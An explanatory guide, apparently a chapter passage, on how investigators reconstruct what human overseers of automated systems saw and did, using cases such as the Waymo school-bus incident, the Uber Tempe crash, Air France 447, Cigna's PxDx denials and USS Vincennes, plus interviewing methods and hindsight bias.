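If nobody saved an image of the screen, the investigator may be able to recreate it. *Replay* means running the stored data through the same version of the interface that the overseer used. A careful replay goes roughly like this:

1. Restore the interface version, with the overseer's permissions, settings and monitor size.
2. Load the data as it stood at the time, without any documents or corrections that arrived later.
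3. Insert the AI system's stored output. Running the model again may produce a different answer.
4. Play events at their original speed, including slow loading and interruptions.
5. Compare the result with any genuine screen image that survives from the same version, even one from another case.

The fifth step is the only check on the other four, though it is tempting to skip. If the replayed page shows the receipt beside the recommendation, but a genuine image from the same afternoon shows documents behind a tab, the reconstruction contains an error.

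Investigators can replay only what the organisation kept. May Mobility says in its letter that it records its remote assistants' screens throughout their shifts but does not keep the raw data streamed to them once a session ends. An investigator could therefore watch exactly what an assistant saw, but not find out what another camera angle would have shown. Waymo trains its assistants on playback of real recorded events, so it can evidently replay some of what its vehicles recorded. Waymo does not say in its letter whether that playback reproduces the assistant's own screen.

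Even a perfect replay shows what the overseer could have seen, not what they looked at. It also makes the interface seem better than it was for the overseer, because the investigator has plenty of time and is prone to hindsight bias.

One way to correct for this is to show the replay to people who don't know the outcome. The insurer could mix the claim into an ordinary batch, give twenty other handlers forty seconds each and count how many stop the refusal. If only two do, the screen conveyed the information poorly. If nineteen do, the investigator should look harder at what was different for the original handler that afternoon. This test measures how noticeable the receipt was to handlers in general, but it can't establish whether a particular handler noticed it. People who suspect a test tend to look more carefully than usual, so the result will probably make the screen seem better than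 it was.

### The school bus in Austin

A driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. Its preliminary public account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers the events in some detail.

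At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear daylight, the bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The Waymo car, which was empty, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

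The evidence that the bus's signals were on is solid and does not depend on Waymo's own records. The bus carried several outside cameras, including some that film vehicles ignoring the stop arms, and the NTSB relied on video evidence for its account. Having such evidence is partly luck. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin produced so many reports because its buses have enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, the reports depend on someone happening to see a car ignore a stop arm.

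From the second link on, the public record is nearly empty. The NTSB has not yet stated:

- which camera views the assistant had, and how sharp they were
- whether a passing car blocked the view of the bus
- how old the images were when they appeared
- when the question arrived and how long the assistant took to answer
- whether the assistant rewound the video, or could have answered "not sure"
- what other requests the assistant had just handled, and how many were waiting
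- what instructions and training the assistant had on school buses
- what the car's own software had concluded about the bus, and whether the assistant could see that

Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. Ordinary latency is unlikely to be the cause, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way figure of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the stop arms were out for far longer than that. A delayed image could explain the assistant's answer only if it dated from before the bus extended its arms, which would probably make it many seconds old. That could happen if the car sent a still picture or the connection froze, so the investigators still need the image timestamps.

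The view of the bus may also have been obstructed. The bus stood in the right-hand westbound lane and the Waymo car in an eastbound lane, so the three cars in the left-hand westbound lane drove between them. The NTSB does not say when the cars passed relative to the question.

The wording of the question is also awkward because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the assistant didn't recognise a school bus, or that they recognised one but thought its lights were off. These mistakes would need different remedies, and a reviewer can't tell which one occurred from a log that holds only the question and the answer.

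The assistant's workload is just as unclear. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That ratio is a poor measure of workload because the assistants do not watch cars continuously. Each assistant handles one request and then returns to a shared pool. Workload therefore depends on how often cars request help, and all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey that figure, which Waymo treats as a trade secret.

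The NTSB has determined only that the assistant's answer was wrong. It has not yet stated a probable cause, and it can't reasonably blame the assistant until it knows what was on the screen. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and none had appeared by early December 2026. Some headlines claimed more than this evidence supports, including School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), which appeared two days after the NTSB's page.

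A good model for the missing evidence already exists. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had been investigating Waymo cars and school buses since October 2025. In a letter sent some six weeks before the Austin incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it demanded for each incident:

- the exact software and hardware version of the car's driving system
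- the time at which the car asked for help
- all video of any remote assistance
- video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it
- a combined display of that video alongside the car's planned path, speed and predictions about other road users

It also asked what criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide whether to pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo changes the assistants' interface. These requests cover nearly everything needed for a replay. The main omissions concern the assistant, as NHTSA did not specifically ask for the age of the images, the assistant's clicks or the other requests in the queue. "All video of remote assistance" could also mean either a recording of the assistant's screen or only the camera footage that the car sent.

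Later events make the assistant's part more important. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The Austin incident came a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another there on 25 March. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since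 March.

An outside observer can't distinguish a car that misjudges a bus from one that stops, asks an assistant and gets a wrong answer. On 12 January the car stopped and asked. Software that makes cars stop more reliably would not by itself have changed the assistant's answer, but software that keeps cars from passing an extended stop arm might have prevented this one from acting on it. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, and Senator Markey's office reasonably asks why this one didn't. For each incident after the update, NHTSA will need to establish whether an assistant answered a question and, if so, what information that person had.

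### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators had much better evidence about the overseer in an earlier crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as completed.

The car's logs showed what the system detected and when it alerted the operator. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact, more than five seconds after first detecting her and too late for anyone to act.

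The operator could also see the road through the windscreen. A camera can record much less than a person in the same seat can see, so video is not a reliable copy of the overseer's view. In the dashcam video the police released, Herzberg seems to appear out of near-total darkness, and some people concluded that no driver could have avoided her. Other people filmed the same stretch of road at night, and it looked far brighter. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

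A camera facing the operator provided the evidence about attention. Tempe police counted 204 downward glances in the footage over 11.8 miles. The operator was looking down for 6 minutes and 47 seconds of just under 22 minutes, or about 31% of the time. The operator was also looking down in the last seconds before the crash, and looked up about half a second before impact according to the police, or about one second according to the NTSB, so even good video leaves some room for judgement.

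The footage alone could not show what the operator was looking at. The operator told the NTSB that they had been monitoring the car's own display, in the middle of the dashboard, and that neither of the two phones in the car had been in use before the crash. If that was true, many of the downward glances might have been part of the job.

Records from the streaming service Hulu contradicted the statement about the phones. They showed that the operator's account had been playing the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., about the time of the crash. The gaze video and the streaming record were strong evidence that the operator had been watching television, and the NTSB named distraction by a personal phone in its probable cause. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators ineffectively and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine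 that usually works.

The operator's lawyers later gave a different account, in which the show was only playing in the background while the operator read work messages on the other phone. The streaming record does not exclude this, since it shows only that a programme was playing. Under either account the operator was looking away from the road, so the dispute hardly changes the finding about attention. But it matters a good deal for prevention, because a ban on personal phones would not stop an employer from sending its safety operators messages while they are meant to be watching the road.

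### Air France 447 and cockpit image recorders

Aircraft carry some of the best recorders in any industry, yet these can leave out part of what the pilots saw. Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft stalled, and within four and a half minutes it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the recorders from the seabed two years later. The flight data recorder had stored about 1,300 kinds of measurement, and the voice recorder had captured the crew's conversation.

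France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, wanted to know why the co-pilot at the controls had kept pulling the nose up. He was in the right-hand seat, but the recorder had stored only the airspeeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument. Investigators therefore had no direct record of the speed displayed to him.

The recorder also did not capture the position of the *flight director* bars, which are lines on the display that show a pilot where to point the aircraft. The BEA worked out from other data that the bars had probably disappeared and reappeared several times, and that at some moments they would have indicated that the nose should go up. The co-pilot may have been following them. If so, his actions are much easier to understand, because the display was guiding him towards the wrong response. The BEA could not establish whether he was, and neither pilot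 mentioned the bars on the voice recording.

This was a reconstruction from data, so it had the same weakness as a replay that nobody can check against a real image of the screen. In 2011 the BEA recommended that regulators require aircraft to record the flight director bars and the flight information on the right-hand display as well as the left. It also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require passenger aircraft to carry a camera that films the whole instrument panel, with very strict rules to keep the recordings confidential. The two proposals complement each other because extra data channels are precise but have to be chosen in advance, and a camera also captures displays that nobody thought to list.

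The NTSB had been recommending cockpit image recorders since 2000. Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, have long opposed the recorders. They argue that a camera would intrude on pilots at work and that recordings would leak or end up in disciplinary cases and lawsuits. They also think that viewers would read too much into a gesture or an expression, and that the money would be better spent on improving data recorders.

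Supporters of cockpit cameras reply that the law already protects the recordings and that the camera need not film anyone's face. US law forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice or video recordings, and ICAO's standards allow designers to keep seated pilots' heads and shoulders out of the picture. The argument about what the camera films is stronger, because confidentiality rules apply to only some of the people who may obtain a recording. In 2011 a French book printed parts of the cockpit conversation from Flight 447 before the BEA had finished its investigation.

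A camera placed over the right-hand seat to leave out the pilots' heads would have recorded the airspeed and the flight director bars, but not whether the co-pilot was looking at them.

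## What a logged approval proves and what it does not

Knowing what was on the screen does not tell an investigator what the overseer did with it. The decision entry does not prove that anyone reviewed the case either, though organisations often treat a named person's approval as proof that someone did.

The insurer's log entry for the water-damage claim contains a handler's name, a time and the words "refusal confirmed". If nobody has altered the log, the entry proves that the claims system received a confirmation at 14:32:07, by the server's clock, from a session logged in under that handler's account. The investigator then knows whom to interview and when the timeline ends. The entry can also show that the approval was a sham, for example if the refusal letter had already gone out at 14:31:50.

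The named handler also probably clicked the button with the claim open, since handlers normally confirm refusals that way. But this inference relies on knowing how the office works, and the investigator needs other records to establish more.

| Inference | Why the entry does not settle it | What might |
|---|---|---|
| The named handler clicked | Colleagues may share a login or use an unlocked computer, and a script can click too | Door records, the device's identity, a password prompt just before the click |
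| The handler approved what the insurer then did | The system may have changed the letter after the click | A version number or hash in the entry |
| The handler read the claim | An unread claim produces the same entry | Document requests, scrolling, notes |
| The handler understood it | A misreading produces the same entry | A reason written at the time |
| The handler could have overruled the system | A forced approval looks like a free one | Permissions, past overrides and how managers reacted to them |

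Software agents make the second inference particularly risky. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes a change to a company's code. A log entry that records Alice's approval does not show which version of the change she approved, what steps the agent took or which policy was in force. Before agents, the person who approved such a change typically also held the credential needed to put it into effect. Now the agent may hold that credential, so the change can go ahead without Alice's approval.

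Some logged approvals do not involve a new human decision. A system may reuse an earlier approval for a case it treats as equivalent, or apply an automatic rule. Investigators should therefore ask the developers to list every way "approved" can get into the log.

A reviewer's authority is hard to judge from permissions alone. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases for the American health insurer Cigna. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day noticed the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial, and corrected the file. She was able to make such corrections, but she says her managers did not want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster.

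### Patterns across many entries

A few hundred log entries can show much better than one whether a reviewer really checked the system's recommendations. Suppose that over four weeks the insurer's handler received 600 recommended refusals, confirmed 597 and overturned three. The 99.5% approval rate means little until the investigator knows how often the system is wrong. The insurer takes a random sample of 300 recommended refusals and asks senior assessors to rework them from the full files, without telling them what anyone decided. They find 15 mistakes, an error rate of 5%.

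- Mistaken refusals to expect in the handler's queue: 600 × 0.05 = 30
- Mistakes the handler caught: 3 at most
- Share caught: 3 ÷ 30 = 10% at most
- Mistaken refusals that reached customers: about 27

The 5% comes from a sample of 300, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%, which would mean 18 to 48 mistakes. Even if there were only 18, the handler caught at most one in six. Bad luck is also a poor explanation, because a handler who caught four mistakes in five would have overturned about 24 refusals, with less than a one in ten million chance of overturning three or fewer.

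The calculation assumes that the handler's claims resemble the sample. If a team leader sends the difficult claims to someone else, the error rate in this handler's queue might be only 0.5%, and three overrides would be about right. Drawing the sample from the handler's own queue is safer.

A small queue of cases shows little about whether an operator is reviewing them. If 5% of a machine's refusals are mistaken, there is a 36% chance that a set of 20 contains no mistakes, so it is unremarkable for an operator to confirm all 20. That chance falls below 5% only at about 60 refusals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the rule that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. This rule works only when the operator has handled enough cases to have met some errors.

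An override rate at the expected level doesn't prove that the review was good either. A handler who overturned 30 refusals at random would match the expected number but catch only one or two of the 30 mistakes. The investigator has to check whether the handler overrode the system on the claims it got wrong.

The timestamps may also show that the handler confirmed claims in batches. Suppose 240 of the 600 confirmations arrived in six groups of 40, with every entry in a group logged in the same second. The handler probably used a button that confirms everything on a list. If each list was open for a minute, the handler had an average of 1.5 seconds per claim. At the 5% rate, those 240 claims would contain about 12 mistakes, and the handler overturned none of them. A minute might be enough, though, if a list contained only duplicates of claims that the insurer had already paid.

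There is no accepted threshold for telling real review from rubber-stamping. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that research on accountability has no shared way to measure it. Technical papers measure hallucination and bias, while papers on governance measure neither oversight nor redress. An investigator therefore has to show the calculation and its assumptions instead of citing a standard.

These patterns are stronger evidence of how handlers generally review refusals than of how one of them reviewed a particular claim. A handler who approves most refusals with little scrutiny may still have read the water-damage file carefully. The pattern may matter more for prevention, because it suggests that about 27 other customers also received wrong refusals.

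### Why a short time can mislead

Decision time is simple to calculate but easy to misread, because some cases take little time to decide. If a customer cancelled a policy two years before the leak and the screen shows the cancellation, five seconds may be enough to confirm a refusal.

The handler may also have read the claim elsewhere or earlier, such as in a team meeting, on paper or in the same file that morning. Suppose a handler opens ten claims in separate tabs, reads them for twenty minutes and then confirms all ten within thirty seconds. An investigator who measures the gaps between entries gets three seconds per claim, although the handler spent about two minutes on each. Long times are no more reliable, because a claim left open for forty minutes may have been open over lunch.

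A short approval time is much stronger evidence of inadequate review when the procedure requires more reading than anyone could do in that time and other logs rule out earlier reading. Comparing the handler's pace on easy and difficult claims also helps. A careful reader usually slows down when documents conflict, so a steady eleven seconds on both kinds would suggest inattention. Planting a few known mistakes in the queue avoids much of this guesswork because it directly tests whether the handler catches them.

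### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about decision times concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), Cigna's system for checking medical bills. It compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the two do not match, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, to sign off on the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took ten seconds, which would be 0.2 seconds each, well below the reported average. The article does not explain how Cigna measured the time.

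Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because reviews took place after treatment. It declined to answer further questions. Cigna has since disputed the figure in court, calling it inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which each side set out its case. It said that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

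The number of denials is informative even without the 1.2-second figure. An internal spreadsheet credited one medical director with 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Former Cigna doctors told Rucker and Armstrong that the spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. A doctor who worked only on these claims, eight hours a day for 40 days, would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna allowed four minutes on its dashboards for a prior authorisation, a decision made before treatment, according to Rucker and Armstrong's article as republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. At that pace, the same claims would have taken over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The comparison is loose because prior authorisations often concern expensive treatment and may need more reading.

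These figures make it very unlikely that this doctor opened each patient's file. The doctor might not have needed to if the job was only to confirm that two codes did not match. A few seconds might be enough for that, but the computer had already made the comparison. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

No override rate or error rate for PxDx is public, so nobody outside Cigna can repeat its calculation. Successful appeals would be a poor substitute for an error rate, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

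Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Under the health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not interpret this term as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm. A court assumes at this stage that such allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors spent.

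Three patients could not pursue those two claims because of missing records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these patients. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the court accepted that the system had not handled their insurance claims. The court's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence it had, but an investigator with access to Cigna's systems would want to check the processing logs as well as the letters.

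The case is still open. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, the court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, and two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026. On 30 October, the two asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed, written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

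### Reasons written at the time

If the handler had typed a reason when confirming the refusal, such as "premium unpaid, no receipt on file", the investigator would know that the handler had considered payment and had either missed the receipt or never seen it.

Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency* that American courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule goes back to a 1943 Supreme Court case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the original explanation is too thin to review, the court can ask for a fuller one. The agency may then elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones.

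The Supreme Court applied the rule in 2020 to the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to people brought to the United States as children. The Department of Homeland Security had ended it in 2017, saying it was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons, which the Court refused to consider. The Court said the rule makes agencies accountable for their decisions and saves the people challenging them from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. An agency that prefers its new reasons can still make a new decision based on them.

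The rule doesn't bind a company reviewing its own incident, but investigators can still use the distinction between elaborating on a reason and adding one. If the handler wrote "policy lapsed" and later explains which date they looked at, they are elaborating, and the investigator can check the explanation against the screen. If they later say they suspected fraud, they are adding a reason. It may be true, but hindsight may have shaped it, so the investigator should look for some sign of that suspicion from the day of the decision.

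It also matters who gave the reason. Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden, a patient in the ProPublica article, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That reason may explain the second doctor's decision, but it is not evidence of what the first doctor considered. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

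Even a reason from the right person at the right time may be weak evidence of why they approved. If the handler chose "policy lapsed" from a menu, or the system filled it in, the text may only repeat the recommendation. Investigators should find out who or what wrote the words, and whether the same words appear in hundreds of other entries.

### Complete, usable, true and right

Brandes separates four properties of a decision record that people often run together.

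| Property | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The required fields are there and do not contradict each other | Software can do it |
| Adequacy | The content is specific enough to explain the decision, limit what it covers, repeat it and challenge it | Someone has to read it |
| Fidelity | What the record states about the decision is true | Compare it with evidence from outside the record |
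| Merits | The decision was right | Re-examine the case |

Brandes calls a record "sufficient" if it is both adequate and true, even if the decision was wrong. Suppose the insurer's handler had written: "Refused because the premium was unpaid at the deadline, according to the payment ledger; the customer can appeal to the complaints team." This could be a specific and truthful account of the handler's reasoning, but the refusal was wrong because the customer had paid. The record would help the investigator find the mistake, since anyone could compare the ledger with the receipt.

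To test what software can detect, Brandes wrote three synthetic records about a disputed data label, the release of an image for an advertising campaign, and a change in a clinical-trial registry. Brandes then made 164 altered copies, each with a single defect. A basic check for the required sections rejected all 51 copies with a section deleted but accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or details that contradicted each other. Three further checks caught all 113.

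These results are weak evidence about real records because Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, as the paper acknowledges. Some individual examples are more informative. The basic check accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were blank. A record that falsely listed a split vote as unanimous passed all four checks, and only a separate log of the votes would have exposed it. A truthful record of a misapplied rule also passed all four, but a careful reader could have found that error by comparing two dates.

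Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons, one from each of 25 online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they restrict a user's content and to file a version of the explanation in a public database. All 25 statements identified the platform that made the decision and the restriction it imposed. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts of the case, which would pass any check for blank fields. None included instructions for challenging the decision, but the database has no field for them, and the law requires platforms to give them to the affected user separately.

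The sample of 25 statements is tiny beside the more than 4.7 billion in the database, and 23 of them came from the same day. A language model graded them and Brandes, who wrote the paper alone, checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the grading. Under a stricter definition of a reason, which Brandes adopted after reading 13 of the statements, the number without one rises from 18 to 24. The sample shows that platforms can fill in a form without giving a reason, but not how often they do. It also concerns content moderation, so it cannot show how well human overseers explain their approvals of AI systems.

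People also change records. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The best protection is to compare the decision entry with a record the overseer could not edit, such as the web server's log.

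## Interviewing the people involved without judging by the outcome

Records can show that the insurer's handler confirmed a refusal without opening the receipt, but only the handler can explain what they expected to find in the file, what they took "policy lapsed" to mean and what they thought would happen if they fell behind the quota. An interview can also establish what counted as normal. If the system had been right about every lapsed policy the handler had checked over six months, leaving the documents tab closed would have seemed reasonable. When the people involved have died, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did, investigators may never be able to answer such questions.

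People who do a job often know about dangers that are missing from the official data. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes research on rock fishing in Australia, where the government had decided to make anglers wear life jackets. The most common cause of drowning in the official data was "unknown". Researchers asked 28 experienced anglers, who named specific causes, such as panicking and running from a large wave, or swimming straight back to the place where they fell in. But the anglers did not mention the danger of leaving the group, which someone had done in a quarter of the drownings.

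People fill gaps in their memory with what usually happens, pick up details from colleagues and forget how unsure they were. A claims handler who has confirmed 600 refusals may describe their usual routine while believing they are describing one particular claim. It helps to interview people separately and soon after the failure, starting from the short account they wrote on the first day.

### The critical decision method

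The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the *critical decision method* in the 1980s from research on how fire commanders make decisions. The interviewer goes through the same event with the person several times, looking for something different each time.

1. **Free account.** The handler tells the whole story without interruption. "Tell me about that claim, from when it appeared" is a good opening. "Why didn't you open the receipt?" is a bad one because it reveals that the receipt matters.
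2. **Timeline.** The interviewer repeats the story back, and together they put the events in order. They mark each point at which the handler's understanding changed or the handler could have done something else.
3. **Decision points.** At each mark, the interviewer asks what the handler saw, expected and wanted to achieve. USENIX lists some useful questions from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, such as whether the situation reminded the person of an earlier experience and whether they had to trade one goal against another.
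4. **What-if questions.** The interviewer changes one detail. Would the handler have opened the documents if the claim had been for £140,000? What might a new colleague have done?

Answers to what-if questions are evidence of how the handler thinks about claims in general, but only weak evidence of what they thought at 14:32. People can also grow more confident of a detail each time they repeat it, whether or not it is accurate, so the interviewer should record the first account and keep it unedited.

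Klein's team designed the method to draw out what willing experts know. It has no special way to detect lies, so an investigator still has to compare the answers with the records.

### When to show the records

Records can help people remember, but they can also replace their original memories with false ones. If the interviewer starts by showing the handler the receipt, the handler may come to remember doubts about the payment that they didn't have at the time.

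Laboratory research partly supports this worry. People who learn the correct answer to a question tend to remember their own earlier estimate as closer to it than it was. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur that found the same effect when people learned the answers only to *other* questions of the same kind. A handler who has read a list of other wrongly refused claims might therefore misremember this one, even if nobody has mentioned it. Making estimates in a laboratory is very different from handling a disputed insurance claim, but it is easy to wait an hour before showing the records.

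A sensible order is to take the handler's free account and build the timeline before showing any records, then show the records one at a time. The replayed screen should come first because it contains only what the handler could have seen. If the account changes, the interviewer notes the change and the record that prompted it, and keeps the original wording.

Holding the records back can feel like a trap, especially to someone who fears for their job. The interviewer can avoid this by explaining at the start that the records exist, that the handler will see them later, and that people's memories often differ from the records.

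### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people can correct for hindsight bias. He gave students in Israel short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper). Each account came with four possible outcomes.

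One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, which was untrue for three of them. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In one run of the experiment, students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who were told the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across six versions of the experiment, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not told in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

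Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students used a seven-point scale to rate the relevance of a statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. They rated it 4.28 if they knew no outcome and 5.78 if they believed the British had won. An investigator who knows about the receipt may likewise overrate every clue that pointed to it.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the outcome still raised their rating of it by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, whose task is the closest to an investigator's, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know what had happened. Among the 94, those who had read an outcome rated it 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

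Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found a clear effect among 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 with all comparisons pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a failed attempt from 2024. The two failures may not be independent, because both studies also examined depressive symptoms and describe their result in nearly the same words.

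Hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, so the evidence for it does not rest on one experiment. But its size varies, so investigators cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed 10 points from their own judgement. Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome did little to help, so it is safer to ask people who do not know the outcome, as in the test with twenty other handlers. An investigator can also list the facts that made the refusal look correct at 14:32.

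### Why the action made sense at the time

Dekker and David Woods, another safety researcher, are closely associated with a different starting question: why did an action make sense to the person who took it, given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention? They assume people rarely come to work intending to do a bad job. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues as warning that reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the problem and miss the dilemmas and uncertainties people faced.

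An interviewer therefore asks the handler, "What did you have in front of you, and what were you trying to get done?" This assumes much less than "Why did you ignore the receipt?", which takes for granted that the handler noticed it. The answer may reveal that a supervisor had just asked the handler to clear the queue by three o'clock.

Critics object that the approach excuses negligence. Almost any action makes sense to the person taking it, including a driver who reads a text message because nothing went wrong the last fifty times. If a review accepts every coherent story, nobody is ever held responsible, and the customer who lost £14,200 has good reason to complain.

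Defenders reply that explaining an action does not mean approving of it. Any separate disciplinary process will also be fairer if the insurer knows what happened. They often add a *substitution test*, in which reviewers consider whether other people with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If most would have, replacing one handler will not prevent more wrong refusals.

The substitution test, which asks whether a peer would have done the same, has its own weakness. If every handler skips the documents, every handler passes. The investigator then has to ask the managers who set the quota why forty seconds per claim made sense to them. A sensible explanation may also be false. The Uber safety operator in Tempe gave a sensible explanation for looking down, but the streaming records cast serious doubt on it.

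### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, and the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically, but people had to identify them.

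Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reports that data tapes from the ship showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Several crew members remembered it descending. One of them, the tactical information coordinator, called out falling altitudes in the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, though his own display would have shown the altitude rising.

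Fogarty's team merged the witnesses' statements with the timeline from the tapes. When the two conflicted, he called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. With their advice, he concluded that stress and "scenario fulfillment" might have played a major part. By this explanation, the coordinator was so convinced that an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might simply have read out the aircraft's distance and others mistook it for altitude. Because the distance was shrinking as the aircraft approached, they would have thought it was descending.

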